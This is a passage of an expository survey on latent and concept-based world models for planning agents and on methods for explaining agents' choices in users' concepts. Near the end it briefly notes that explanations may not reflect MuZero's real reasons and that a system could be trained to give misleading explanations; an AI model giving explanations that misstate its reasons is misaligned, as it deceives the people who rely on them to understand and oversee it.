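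## World models that predict concepts and world models that predict hidden vectors

A written plan is easy to read, but the agent may not follow it. An agent that plans with a latent world model does choose its actions by predicting where they lead, but those predictions are hard to read because each predicted situation is a list of unlabeled numbers.

Such a model has an encoder h and a dynamics model f. The encoder turns an observation x, usually an image, into a latent state z = h(x). The dynamics model predicts the next latent state, zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ), from the current one and an action. Feeding each prediction back into f with another action gives a rollout, a predicted future several steps long. According to *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), a good model recovers all the information about the state from the observations, so that it can be used for many tasks,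 and its rollouts follow the environment's real dynamics.

### Training a latent state

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games with such a model. Its latent state is trained to predict rewards, the value of a position and the moves a search would pick, but not to reproduce the board. MuZero chooses moves by running a tree search over latent states. On the key-and-door grid, its vector would have to encode whether the agent has the key, because that affects later reward, but could leave out the colour of the walls. Training the vector this way is close to selecting concepts by their effect on decisions, except that nobody can read which facts the vector contains.

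The Dreamer agents also learn to reconstruct the image from the latent state. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which describes the third version, found that its performance depended mostly on this reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards. Dreamer trains a policy by trial and error on rollouts of its model, which the survey *World Models* (2026) calls learning through latent imagination. Unlike MuZero, Dreamer then acts directly from this policy during play, without rolling the model forward.

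Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, drop the reconstruction and train the model to predict the next latent state. This invites a failure called collapse. If the encoder gives every image of the grid the same vector, the next vector is perfectly predictable, the error is zero and the model is useless. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevent collapse with one extra term:

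L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the one the encoder produces from the next image. The second projects a batch of vectors onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any projection that doesn't follow a bell curve. Projections of identical vectors don't follow one, so this term penalises collapse.

LeWorldModel receives its goal as a picture, which the encoder turns into a vector z_g. The planner searches for the actions whose rollout ends closest to z_g after H steps, minimising ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖². It samples action sequences at random, keeps the best ones and samples again around them. A picture of the goal specifies much more than "at goal" does. On the grid, it would also show the door open and the key gone from the floor, and the planner cannot determine which of these details matter.

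The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a competing model that uses a large pre-trained image encoder. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into a target position, it outperformed both of the other JEPA planners tested. It did worse than them on the simplest task, moving between two rooms, possibly because such a simple world has too little variety for the hidden vectors to follow a bell curve in 192 dimensions.

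Maes and colleagues also trained linear probes, which estimate a named quantity as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. In Push-T, the probes' estimates correlated with the true values at 0.986 for the block's location and 0.902 for its angle. So a latent state can contain information about quantities that people have names for, even though nobody trained the model to represent them.

### What latent models can do in 2026

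*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which stands out among these systems because it learned a very long task from recordings alone. The task was to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 trained on 2,541 hours of recorded play. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it made a stone pickaxe over 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and it found diamonds 0.7% of the time. An agent built on a pre-trained vision-language model made the iron pickaxe 11% of the time. The third Dreamer had already found diamonds in every training run, but only by playing the game for up to 100 million steps.

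The researchers also asked a person to play inside the world model, which generated every frame in response to the player's key presses. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. Most of the model's knowledge can come from video without any record of the player's actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model achieved 85% to 100% of the benefit of having actions for all of it, depending on the measure.

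None of the concept planners in the earlier sections has learned such detailed control from video. UniPred and pix2pred plan from camera images, but they start with prebuilt skills. However, Dreamer 4 relied on people for its abstract plan to reach the diamond. During the tests, it followed a fixed sequence of named subtasks, and its latent model handled the movements. The model's memory also covers only 9.6 seconds (192 frames) of a 20-minute task.

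*Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) uses one vision-language model as both world model and policy, and alternates between acting in the environment and planning in the latent state. *world2vec* (2026) gives the equation of motion in latent space a readable vector form so that scientists can interpret the dynamics. This could make a model easier to study even if it contains no named concepts.

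### How errors grow with the horizon

Errors compound in a rollout because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose a model places the agent correctly 99% of the time at each step, and one mistake makes every later prediction wrong. The chance that the rollout is still right is 78% after 25 steps, 67% after 40 and 13% after 200. With three abstract steps, such as get-key, open-door and go-to-goal, the chance would be 97% at the same accuracy per step. This is a reason to plan with abstract steps even if nobody reads the plan.

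Maes and colleagues say that their planner is still restricted to short horizons for this reason. It carries out only the first few actions, then encodes a new image and plans again, which clears the accumulated error but doesn't let the agent plan any further ahead. Searching adds to the problem, because a planner that compares many rollouts tends to pick one that looks good only because of the model's mistakes. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a related fault in planners that generate target states, most of which accept targets that the agent can never reach. On the grid, such a target might be an open door with the key still on the floor. Adding a learned check on whether a target is feasible improved several kinds of planner.

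### Concept-Grounded World Models

If the rules of a world are known exactly, applying them adds no error. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built on this principle, the Concept-Grounded World Model (CGWM). People write the rules, and a neural network learns to recognise the concepts that the rules mention. The system uses these concepts for both representation and search, and a person can read every predicted state.

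The main test game, Two Rooms, resembles the key-and-door grid with a button in place of the key. The agent steps on the button to open a door, then walks to a goal in the other room, avoiding lava. The grid has 9 × 15 cells, and the concepts are agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door. The encoder gives each concept a degree of truth between 0 and 1 in each cell, for a total of 810 numbers. Each number depends only on the pixels of its own cell. The designers therefore built the cell locations into the network, which would be much harder to do for a photograph of a kitchen.

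The rules are in linear temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. X means "at the next step", G means "at every step" and F means "at some step". This is one of the transition rules:

(agent(1,2) ∧ right ∧ ¬wall(1,3)) → X agent(1,3)

Under one transition rule, if the agent is in cell (1,2), moves right, and there is no wall in cell (1,3), then it is in (1,3) at the next step. Since the encoder's outputs are degrees of truth, the program needs arithmetic for "and" and "not". In the version used for learning, "and" multiplies the values and "not" subtracts a value from 1. If "agent in (1,2)" has a truth of 0.9, "moves right" has 1, and "wall in (1,3)" has 0.2, then "agent in (1,3)" has a truth of 0.9 × 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72 at the next step. The dynamics model consists entirely of transition rules like this one, so none of it has to be learned.

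### Learning from labels on whole trajectories

Nobody tells the encoder where the agent or the lava is. Each training trajectory in Two Rooms comes with just three yes-or-no labels, which record whether the agent ever reached the goal, whether it ever stepped on lava and whether the door ever opened. The loss has four parts:

L = L_spec + L_cons + L_pred + λ_H · L_H

L_spec compares the three labels with the truth of formulas such as F on-lava, computed from the encoder's outputs for the whole trajectory. L_pred compares the state the transition rules predict with the state the encoder finds in the next image. For example, if the recorded action is "right", the object the encoder identifies as the agent should appear one cell to the right unless something blocks it. This constraint rules out most wrong answers.

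L_cons penalises violations of constraints, which are further rules that hold in every trajectory. One constraint says that if the agent tries to move right and stays where it was, the next cell is a wall. In Two Rooms, the rule makes an exception for the closed door. Suppose the encoder gives "agent in (1,2)" a truth of 0.9 before and after the move, and "wall in (1,3)" a truth of 0.3. The "if" part then has a truth of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the whole rule has a truth of 1 − 0.81 + 0.81 × 0.3 = 0.43. The penalty is −ln 0.43, or about 0.84. Raising the wall's truth to 0.9, the intended correction, reduces the penalty to 0.08. But lowering the truth of "agent in (1,2)" to 0.1 at both moments reduces it further, to 0.007, even though the agent is there. The training program therefore blocks corrections to the "if" part, so that this rule can change only the wall's truth.

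The last term, L_H, discourages the encoder from settling on values near 0 or 1 too early. Its weight falls to zero halfway through training. With 3,200 trajectories, the full method recognised the concepts in Two Rooms with an F1 of 1.00. This fell to 0.63 without L_H and to 0.25 without the block on corrections. Correct rules and correct labels are therefore not enough to ensure that the encoder's outputs match the concepts they are named after, because an encoder can learn a wrong interpretation that satisfies many of the rules.

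With the precautions, fifty trajectories (150 yes-or-no labels) were enough to reach an F1 of 0.98. Andreoni and colleagues also adapted an earlier system, NeSy-MM, and gave it the same rules and labels, but it reached only 0.78 with 3,200 trajectories.

### Planning by making the goal truer

To plan, CGWM encodes the first image and then uses only the rules. The goal is F at-goal, "the agent is at the goal at some step". A plan is a table of weights with one row for each time step and one column for each of the four moves, and at first no move has a clearly higher weight than the others. The program applies the rules to this blend of moves and computes how true the goal becomes. It then calculates how a small increase in each weight would affect that truth value, and adjusts all the weights to make the goal truer. This is gradient ascent, the method used to train neural networks, applied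 to the plan instead of the network. CGWM improves 128 plans in parallel for 300 rounds, adding random noise so that they don't get stuck, and then carries out the highest-weighted move in each row of the best plan.

Planning worked better when "and" took the smallest of the truth values and "or" took the largest. Training the encoder with this arithmetic failed, so the researchers trained it with a different version and switched to this one for planning. The switch required no retraining and no change to the rules.

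CGWM plans in single moves, up to 40 of them in Two Rooms. Its concepts also record the position of everything that matters in the game, so they don't merge any raw states that differ in a relevant way. CGWM therefore gets none of the savings from abstraction that make get-key and open-door useful. Its list of 810 truth values is readable mainly because a person can view it as a map.

### The comparison with LeWorldModel

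Andreoni and colleagues compared CGWM with a version of LeWorldModel that they adapted to grids. They gave LeWorldModel a separate vector for each cell, a reward signal at every frame and about four times as many training steps. It planned by gradient ascent on predicted reward and saw a new image every five moves, while CGWM saw only the first image. These changes favoured LeWorldModel. Its original design, with one vector for the whole image, lost track of the agent within ten predicted steps.

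The researchers trained each model with ten random seeds. They trained a linear probe on LeWorldModel's latent states to measure how well those states encode the concepts. The table gives the F1 score for the two concepts that change during a game of Two Rooms, the agent and the door.

| Model | Training trajectories | First image | After 10 predicted steps | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
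| CGWM | 3,200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CGWM | 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LeWorldModel | 3,200 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| LeWorldModel | 50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The first column of scores is the same for both models, so LeWorldModel's states represented the concepts just as accurately when it encoded a real image. The models differ only when they predict. LeWorldModel's errors grow quickly and then level off, perhaps because the average includes the door, which stays open once it has opened.

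The planning tests used the same 100 instances per seed for both models. In the second game, Ice Slider, the agent slides across an 8 × 8 grid until a rock or the edge stops it, and it must stop on the goal.

| Test | CGWM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with a button and door but no lava | 100.0% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms with lava and a changed door rule | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100.0% | 69.1% |
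| Ice Slider, only as many moves as the shortest solution | 100.0% | 3.6% |

CGWM and LeWorldModel both solved nearly every instance of Two Rooms when it had no button or lava. CGWM solved 96.3% of instances with lava and 88.4% with three times as much lava as in training. LeWorldModel rarely reached the goal in that layout.

In the changed-rule test, the door starts opening and closing at every step once the agent has pressed the button, and it crushes an agent standing in the doorway. The researchers rewrote CGWM's transition rules to match and left its encoder unchanged. LeWorldModel had no rules to rewrite and received no examples of the new door, so it planned as if the door still worked the old way. The test shows that being able to edit a world model by hand is an advantage when someone knows what has changed. It doesn't measure which model would discover the change sooner.

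In Ice Slider, the probe still found the agent in LeWorldModel's states with an F1 of 0.98 after five predicted moves and 0.95 after 20. Errors that small hardly seem enough to explain the 3.6% success rate in the last row. Part of the explanation is that the test allows no spare moves, so a single poor choice causes failure even with replanning. The search may also have favoured action sequences that the model overrated, which the F1 on recorded games wouldn't show.

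CGWM's failures probably come from its planner. Each layout of Two Rooms has at most 270 possible situations, because the agent can be in at most 135 cells and the door can be open or shut. Given correct concepts and rules, a breadth-first search would always find a shortest plan. In the layout with extra lava, changing only the arithmetic used for planning lowered CGWM's success from 88.4% to 68.6%. Andreoni and colleagues chose gradient ascent because they hope to combine symbols with continuous quantities later, which a classical search handles less easily.

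### Separating concepts from given rules

CGWM and LeWorldModel differ in two ways: CGWM has named concepts and complete, correct rules, while LeWorldModel has hidden vectors and had to learn its dynamics from examples. Both capture the contents of the first image equally well, so the rules most likely explain the gap in planning. A direct test would pass the probe's output from LeWorldModel's first state to CGWM's rules and planner. Because the probe's F1 for the concepts is 1.00, this hybrid should plan about as well as CGWM. It would need more labels, though, since the probe was trained on the true contents of every cell in up to 300 trajectories, while CGWM needed only three labels per trajectory. The planning scores don't measure CGWM's most original result, which is learning the concepts from so few labels.

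Exact rules also produce consistent errors when they are incomplete. If a crate blocked the way in Two Rooms and no rule mentioned crates, CGWM would predict that the agent walks through it. It would make this error in every rollout and couldn't detect it, because it processes only one image. Andreoni and colleagues list the need for complete knowledge of the rules as a limitation, along with the need for fully visible concepts and a world without chance, and suggest learning the missing rules from data.

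An earlier system offers a fairer test because it learned its transitions. Qian, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concept-Based Causal Transition and Symbolic Reasoning for Visual Planning*, trained a network to describe a household object with six vectors, one each for its type, horizontal position, vertical position, rotation, colour and size. The training images came in pairs that differed in one known respect. A clustering program then replaced each vector with the nearest of a few standard values, and the planner searched over these symbols, using transition probabilities counted from the training data. On the simplest tasks, moving an object across an empty workbench, the system succeeded 97.9% of the time. A version that searched over the vectors without rounding them to symbols succeeded 65.8% of the time. On the hardest tasks, with obstacles, dye and rotation, the figures were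 55.1% and 9.8%. On real photographs, without further training, the full system's success rate ranged from 52% on the simplest tasks to 11% on the hardest.

Rounding probably helps because it erases small errors before they can add up. If each predicted move is off by a tenth of a cell in the same direction, the object is in the wrong cell after six moves. If the program rounds to the nearest cell after every move, the error never exceeds a tenth of a cell. The symbolic planner also had checks that ruled out illegal moves, so rounding may not fully explain the results. Rounding works just as well on symbols without names, such as Latplan's codes, so these results are evidence for planning with discrete states, whether or not a person can interpret those states.

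### Learning the rules instead

The opposite arrangement gives the agent its concepts and lets it learn the rules. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) tested this with WorldCloner, which reads facts such as "the door is locked" directly from MiniGrid and learns rules for what each action changes. A neural policy trains on a mixture of real experience and rollouts from these rules. After each agent mastered a task, the game changed without warning. The table shows how many steps each agent took to recover in the changed game, averaged over three runs. PPO is a standard learning method without a world model.

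| Change | WorldCloner | DreamerV2 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 980,000 | 530,000 | 2,250,000 |
| Lava becomes safe, opening a shortcut | 83,000 | never adapted | 139,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly, closing a shortcut | 1,070,000 | 1,050,000 | 2,080,000 |

The clear advantage of concepts disappears when the rules are learned. WorldCloner received perfect concepts, while DreamerV2, an older version of Dreamer, worked from images. Even so, WorldCloner took longer to adapt to the new key and about as long to adapt to the deadly lava. It needed far fewer policy updates, 1.6 million against 382 million for the new key, because DreamerV2 trains entirely on rollouts. Balloch attributes DreamerV2's failure on the shortcut to how heavily its policy depends on the accuracy of its world model. The old route still reached the goal, so the model kept predicting that the lava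 was harmful, and the policy trained on those predictions kept avoiding it. An agent with readable rules could make the same mistake, but a person could find the outdated rule about lava and delete it.

### Concept Bottleneck World Models

WorldCloner needs a game that outputs facts about its state. For robots that work from camera images, Balloch modified DreamerV3 to create the Concept Bottleneck World Model (CBWM), which learns both the concepts and the dynamics. A recurrent network still carries a latent state from one step to the next, but the parts that reconstruct the image and predict the reward no longer receive that state directly. They and the policy instead receive a set of vectors, one for each named concept, such as whether a mug is in the scene.

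For each concept, the network computes one vector for "present" and another for "absent", and mixes them according to the probability that the concept is present. Like some of the tag-playing robots, the model also has a residual, in this case one extra vector, for what the named concepts leave out. The loss adds two terms to Dreamer's own:

L = L_task + β_con · L_con + β_orth · L_orth

L_con penalises wrong concept predictions. L_orth penalises overlap between the residual and the concept vectors, measured by the size of their inner products, which are zero when two vectors are at right angles.

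Balloch first trained the model on recordings of a simulated arm doing 90 pick-and-place tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each, plus some random movements. The model predicted the concepts with an average accuracy of 91.9%, although many objects were small or partly hidden. That figure is hard to judge without an F1 score, because a detector that always predicted "absent" would also be very accurate for objects that appear in few scenes.

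The model then learned one task by trial and error and had to adapt to a changed version. When the target became a different kind of object, or an obstacle in the arm's path was added or removed, CBWM adapted more efficiently than a model with the same architecture but no concept labels. When the starting position of the arm or the object changed, the two did about equally well. This fits with the fact that the concepts record which objects are present but hardly anything about where they are. Concepts that the change did not affect also stayed more stable in CBWM. Keeping the right-angle penalty without the labels gave some of the same benefit, but the results varied widely between runs.

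The residual makes CBWM workable but much harder to interpret. The arm needs a mug's position to pick it up, and the concept "mug present" doesn't include that. The position has to reach the policy through the residual or through extra detail in the concept vectors (leakage). A display of the named concepts would therefore leave out the information that guides the arm. The right-angle penalty doesn't prevent this because it controls the vectors' directions, not what they encode. The residual can be at right angles to the "mug" vector and still encode the mug's exact location.

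An experiment could measure how much the policy relies on the residual by replacing the residual with its average value and seeing how far the reward falls. Balloch reports no such test. If the reward hardly changed, the concept vectors would contain nearly all the information the policy uses, though possibly in details that their names don't mention. A sharp fall would mean that the model is mainly a latent planner, even though some of its concept labels are accurate.

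## Explaining a choice in the user's concepts

People can ask why an agent chose its plan even if the agent has no named concepts to show them. They usually have an alternative plan in mind, which researchers call a foil, and want a contrastive explanation of why the agent chose its plan instead of the foil.

The agent can explain its choice by showing that the user's alternative, the foil, either fails or is less efficient than the agent's plan. A foil fails if one of its actions has an unmet precondition or if its last action doesn't reach the goal. On the key-and-door grid, if someone asks why the agent doesn't walk straight to the door, the answer is that opening the door requires the key. If they suggest a roundabout route to the key, the answer might be that their route takes 31 moves and the agent's takes 25. If the foil is more efficient than the plan, the agent should switch to it.

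People give similar answers when they explain plans themselves. For *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues gave 20 people four planning problems, such as delivering packages by truck, and asked why a change to each plan made it slower or impossible. Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described the difference, such as one plan having more steps. The most common reasons were preconditions and how long actions take.

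The researchers also tested whether each reason was a real cause. They deleted the rule it referred to and checked whether the gap between the two plans closed. If D is the gap in cost before the deletion and D′ the gap after it, the share explained is

1 − D′/D

Suppose a delivery takes 40 minutes with a small truck and 55 with a large one that exceeds a bridge's weight limit. If removing the limit changes the times to 40 and 43 minutes, the gap shrinks from 15 minutes to 3, so the limit explains 1 − 3/15, or 80%, of it. By this test, 159 of the 265 reasons that people gave explained the whole gap and 48 explained none of it, so even reasons that people find natural need checking. In one problem, several people blamed the time a satellite needs to switch on a second instrument, but the satellite can do that while doing something else.

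### Eliminating candidate preconditions

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) developed a way to answer contrastive questions about agents whose internal models people can't read. The model can be a neural network or a simulator, as long as a program can try out actions in it. Users supply the concepts and examples of states where each is true or false, and the program trains a classifier to detect each concept.

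The main example comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to jump over a skull to reach a key. A user asks why the agent doesn't just walk left. The program simulates this foil, finds that walking left fails beside the skull, and looks for a concept that the action requires but that state lacks. It starts with every missing concept as a candidate, then tries the action in other sampled states. Whenever the action works, it deletes the candidates that are false in that state, since the action worked without them.

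The same procedure works on the grid. Suppose that the user's concepts include "key held", "lamp on" and "window open", and that all three are false when the agent fails to open the door. The program then tries open-door in four other states beside the shut door:

| Sample | True in this state | Does the door open? | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp on | no | key held, lamp on, window open |
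| 2 | key held, lamp on | yes | key held, lamp on |
| 3 | key held, window open | yes | key held |
| 4 | key held | yes | key held |

Sample 1 eliminates nothing, because it shows that the lamp isn't enough to open the door, but the action might still need both the lamp and something else. After sample 3, only "key held" is left, so the program can report that the door didn't open because the agent lacked the key. It reports only one missing precondition even if there are several, because research on human explanations suggests that people prefer short ones.

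If the user had not thought of "key held", sample 2 would have eliminated "window open" and sample 3 "lamp on", leaving no candidates. An empty list means the vocabulary is insufficient, and the program can ask the user for more concepts. Someone still has to think of the right concept, and the researchers suggest highlighting the parts of the image that matter to the agent as a hint.

The samples come from short random walks that start from states in the plan or the foil, so the rule the program finds may hold only near those states. Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, give an example from the same game. A player with a sword can safely touch the skull, so the full precondition for walking left is "not next to the skull, or has the sword". There is no sword on the first screen, so a program that samples only there would find the simpler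 rule "not next to the skull". That rule answers the user's question but would be misleading later in the game.

### Confidence in an explanation

A candidate can also survive by luck. If the lamp is on in 90% of all states, it will probably be on in the first few states where the door opens, whether or not the door needs it. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that each candidate is a real precondition. In the simplest case, the classifiers make no errors and a candidate starts with a probability of 0.5. After the action has worked in n sampled states, with the concept true in all of them, the probability is

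1 / (1 + pⁿ)

where p is how often the concept is true in general. After three such samples, a concept that is true in 20% of states has a probability of 0.99, while one that is true in 90% has only 0.58.

Real classifiers make errors, and a single missed detection could eliminate the right answer. The full version therefore lowers a candidate's probability when the concept seems absent, and drops the candidate only when its probability falls below 0.01.

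Concepts that tend to occur together are harder to tell apart. In the layout where a crate blocks the key, the agent can have the key only after storing the crate, so "crate stored" is true whenever the door opens. Both concepts remain candidates, but "key held" gets the higher probability because it is true less often. Sampling cannot distinguish two concepts that are true in exactly the same states. Many of the concepts users supplied in the study overlapped in this way, although the calculation treated them as independent.

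### When the alternative works but costs more

When a foil works, the program looks for concepts that give the foil's actions a high cost. For each action and concept, it uses the lowest cost it has seen for that action in any state where the concept is true. In a modified version of Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the program might report that attacking costs at least 500 when the skull is on the left, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

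The explanation is complete once these minimum costs add up to more than the cost of the plan. In one version of Sokoban, pushing the box costs 10 with a switch off and 1 with it on. A foil with three pushes while the switch is off therefore costs at least 30. If the agent's plan costs 20, the program doesn't need to mention any of the foil's other moves. The program first tries to build the explanation with one concept per step and allows more only if that fails. It estimates the minimum costs by sampling, so the true minimums may be lower if it never tried a lower-cost case.

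The researchers tested both kinds of explanation on four foils in Montezuma's Revenge and on several versions of Sokoban. They wrote the concepts for Montezuma's Revenge themselves. For Sokoban, 13 students played the game and described what they thought mattered, which produced 25 concepts for one version and 38 for another. The classifiers were over 99% accurate on average, and the program found the right explanation every time. Its confidence was above 0.99 for the costs in Sokoban. In Montezuma's Revenge, it was 0.86 for one foil but only about 0.5 for the other three, which involved common concepts whose presence is weak evidence.

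### Do these explanations help people?

In a preference test, 19 of 20 people preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition to one that only showed which action failed and where. Another 20 people compared an explanation of how concepts affect costs with a list of the cost of each action. The paper's main table gives 16 in favour of the concept explanation, but its appendix gives 14. Only the higher figure would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Participants rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5, and some wanted to know which actions would have worked.

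A second experiment measured how well participants played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box, a rule they weren't told. After each invalid move, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group saw the missing precondition, while the other saw a saliency map, an image highlighting the areas an AI player would focus on, which always included the switch. The researchers collected 60 responses and discarded 12 from people who didn't report looking at the explanation.

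| Explanation | Participants | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The result is good evidence that people learn a hidden rule faster from a sentence than from a highlighted image, but weaker evidence that they understand an agent better, because the explanations were about the participants' own mistakes. In CW-Net's user studies, by contrast, people had to predict what a car would do.

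### Correcting the listener's model

An explanation can state a true precondition without correcting the listener's misunderstanding. For example, someone who suggests walking straight to the door may know that locked doors need keys but believe that this one is unlocked. In model reconciliation, which Chakraborti and colleagues proposed in 2017, the planner compares its own model of the task with the listener's and explains the differences relevant to its plan.

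Suppose the planner's operator for open-door requires "key held" and the listener's doesn't. In the listener's model, the agent's trip to the key is unnecessary. Adding this one precondition to the listener's model makes the plan that skips the key fail there too, so the listener can see why the agent's plan is better. The listener may also be wrong about the door's colour, but the planner can leave that out because correcting it wouldn't change which plan is best. *Bridging the Gap* describes its method as a special case of this approach in which the listener's model starts empty.

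Planners rarely know exactly what a listener believes. In *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) infer these beliefs from the listener's question. They assume that the listener's model is a simplified version of the planner's, with some facts missing from every precondition and effect. If five facts might be missing, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible listener models. The foil, which is the alternative plan the listener suggests, narrows these down because it must work in the listener's own model.

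In one example, a rover on Mars returns to its base before it samples a rock, and an operator asks why it doesn't go directly to the rock. Going directly works only in a model that ignores the battery, so the planner explains that sampling requires a charge above 75% and that the rover recharges at the base. An engineer might instead propose charging from the solar panels on the way. This alternative plan, or foil, shows that the engineer already knows about the battery, so the useful answer is that the panels are not active.

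The planner doesn't need to know exactly what the listener knows. An explanation that refutes the foil for the least informed person who could have suggested it also refutes it for anyone who knows more, because adding a missing fact can only add restrictions. A plan that fails in a simple model therefore also fails in a more detailed one.

Finding the shortest explanation is harder. If the listener suggests several foils and each missing fact refutes some of them, the planner needs the smallest set of facts that together refute them all. This is the set-cover problem in another form. The researchers prove that deciding whether k facts are enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the fact that refutes the most remaining foils relative to its cost, is usually good enough. In tests on a satellite-planning problem with four foils,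 the cost of its explanations was only 1.4% higher than the best possible, and it took about 68% less time to find them.

The listener may also hold false beliefs, in which case the planner can no longer infer what they know from the foil. It can still look for a set of facts that is enough on its own to refute the foil, and explain those facts correctly.

To test whether less detail helps, Sreedharan and colleagues had 28 students play Sokoban with a hidden switch rule. After an invalid move, half saw the full model of the game and half saw a version reduced to the facts behind their mistakes. Students who saw the reduced version finished in 163.5 seconds on average, compared with 200.9 for the others, and reported a lower workload (8.4 against 10.1). With 14 people per group, this is modest evidence that shorter explanations are easier to use. The study didn't test whether the program can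 judge how much a person knows, because the researchers chose the facts directly from each failed move.

### Finding out what an agent can do

To ask a contrastive question, people need some idea of what else the agent could have done, and a list of its basic actions may not give them one. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, give the example of a game based on The Legend of Zelda. The agent's actions are keystrokes, but a user wants to know whether it can defeat the monster. The answer depends on how well the agent plans, so two agents with the same keystrokes can have different capabilities.

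The program needs the agent, a simulator and a set of user concepts with a test for each. It gives the agent random tasks, records the states it passes through and translates them into the user's concepts. Most steps don't change any concept, so the program deletes the repeated states. On the grid, the agent's 25 moves would shrink to four abstract states: no concepts true; key held; key held and door open; and key held, door open and at goal. Each of the three changes between these states is a candidate capability. The program then replaces particular objects with variables and merges the candidates that match.

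As with pix2pred's plastic cup, successful recordings alone don't show which conditions are necessary, so the program tests them. The capability may require a concept to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. For each concept, the program gives the agent a task whose outcome would differ between two of these possibilities. Here, it could start the agent without the key and have it try to open the door without picking the key up. If the agent fails, the program adds "key held" to the precondition.

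The resulting operators describe the agent as well as the game. In the Zelda example, one operator means that a player next to a living monster can reach a state in which the monster is defeated. A weaker agent in the same game might not have that operator. The researchers report that users found such descriptions easier to understand and reason with than the agent's basic actions. The method assumes that actions have no random effects and that the agent can observe everything relevant.

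### The same concepts for training and explanation

The methods so far leave the agent unchanged. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) instead uses one set of concepts both to train an agent and to explain its moves. It defines "concept" more narrowly than most researchers do, requiring that a concept relate to the agent's goal. In chess, "king safety" meets this requirement but "knight on A4" doesn't.

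The system trains a network to turn each game situation and each explanation into a vector, so that matching pairs are close together. The loss for a pair is (d − y)², where d is the distance between the two vectors and y is 0 if the explanation fits the situation and 1 if it doesn't. At a distance of 0.2, a matching pair has a loss of 0.04 and a mismatched pair has a loss of 0.64. To explain a move, the system finds the explanation whose vector is closest to the situation's. During training, it also gives the agent an extra reward when the closest explanation contains a concept, such as blocking an opponent's winning move. People still set the size of each reward.

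The researchers tested this with MuZero, the latent planner from the previous section. In the board game Connect 4, the extra rewards let it reach a similar win rate with about 200,000 fewer training steps, even though the system picked the wrong explanation 13.9% of the time. In Lunar Lander, where the player lands a spacecraft, MuZero learned about as fast as with an existing reward function written by experts. The concepts came from that function, so a large gain was unlikely.

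To test whether the explanations also helped people, the researchers had participants play three games, watch a trained agent with one type of explanation, and play three more. Among the 75 Connect 4 participants, those who saw the concepts improved more than those who saw only the agent's moves, the moves with their estimated values, or no explanation.

In Lunar Lander, the agent acts many times a second, and the same concepts apply to almost every action. In a study with 105 participants, people given complete concept explanations did not improve significantly more than those given none. People did so only when the system both left out the less urgent concepts and grouped repeated actions, as in "for the next 4 steps, alternate left and right engines to reduce tilt". The researchers set the urgency thresholds by hand.

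These studies show that concepts can teach people to play better, but not that the concepts explain why MuZero made a move. The concepts influenced its training, but its search doesn't use them, and a separate network selects the explanation. An explanation such as "blocks the opponent's win" may therefore accurately describe a move that MuZero chose for another reason. Das and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately train such a system to give misleading explanations.

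### Explanations from the planner's own quantities

A planner can avoid this gap if its decisions depend on a few quantities that people understand. Stein, in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, built such a planner for robots that search for a goal in an unfamiliar building. Each option is an unexplored area, such as the far end of a hallway. For each, a neural network estimates from camera images the chance P that it leads to the goal, the cost S of reaching the goal if it does, and the cost E of exploring it if it doesn't. If D is the cost of getting to the area and N the expected cost of continuing elsewhere after a failure, the expected cost of the option is

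Q = D + P · S + (1 − P) · (E + N)

Suppose hallway A has D = 5, P = 0.8, S = 20, E = 30 and N = 40. Its expected cost is 5 + 16 + 14 = 35. If hallway B has an expected cost of 45, the robot chooses A. To explain why, Stein's program looks for a change in the estimates that would reverse the choice. If B's expected cost stays at 45, the two hallways tie when P for A is 0.6. Its explanation is that the robot would have chosen B if it had given A less than a 60% chance of leading to the goal, instead of 80%.

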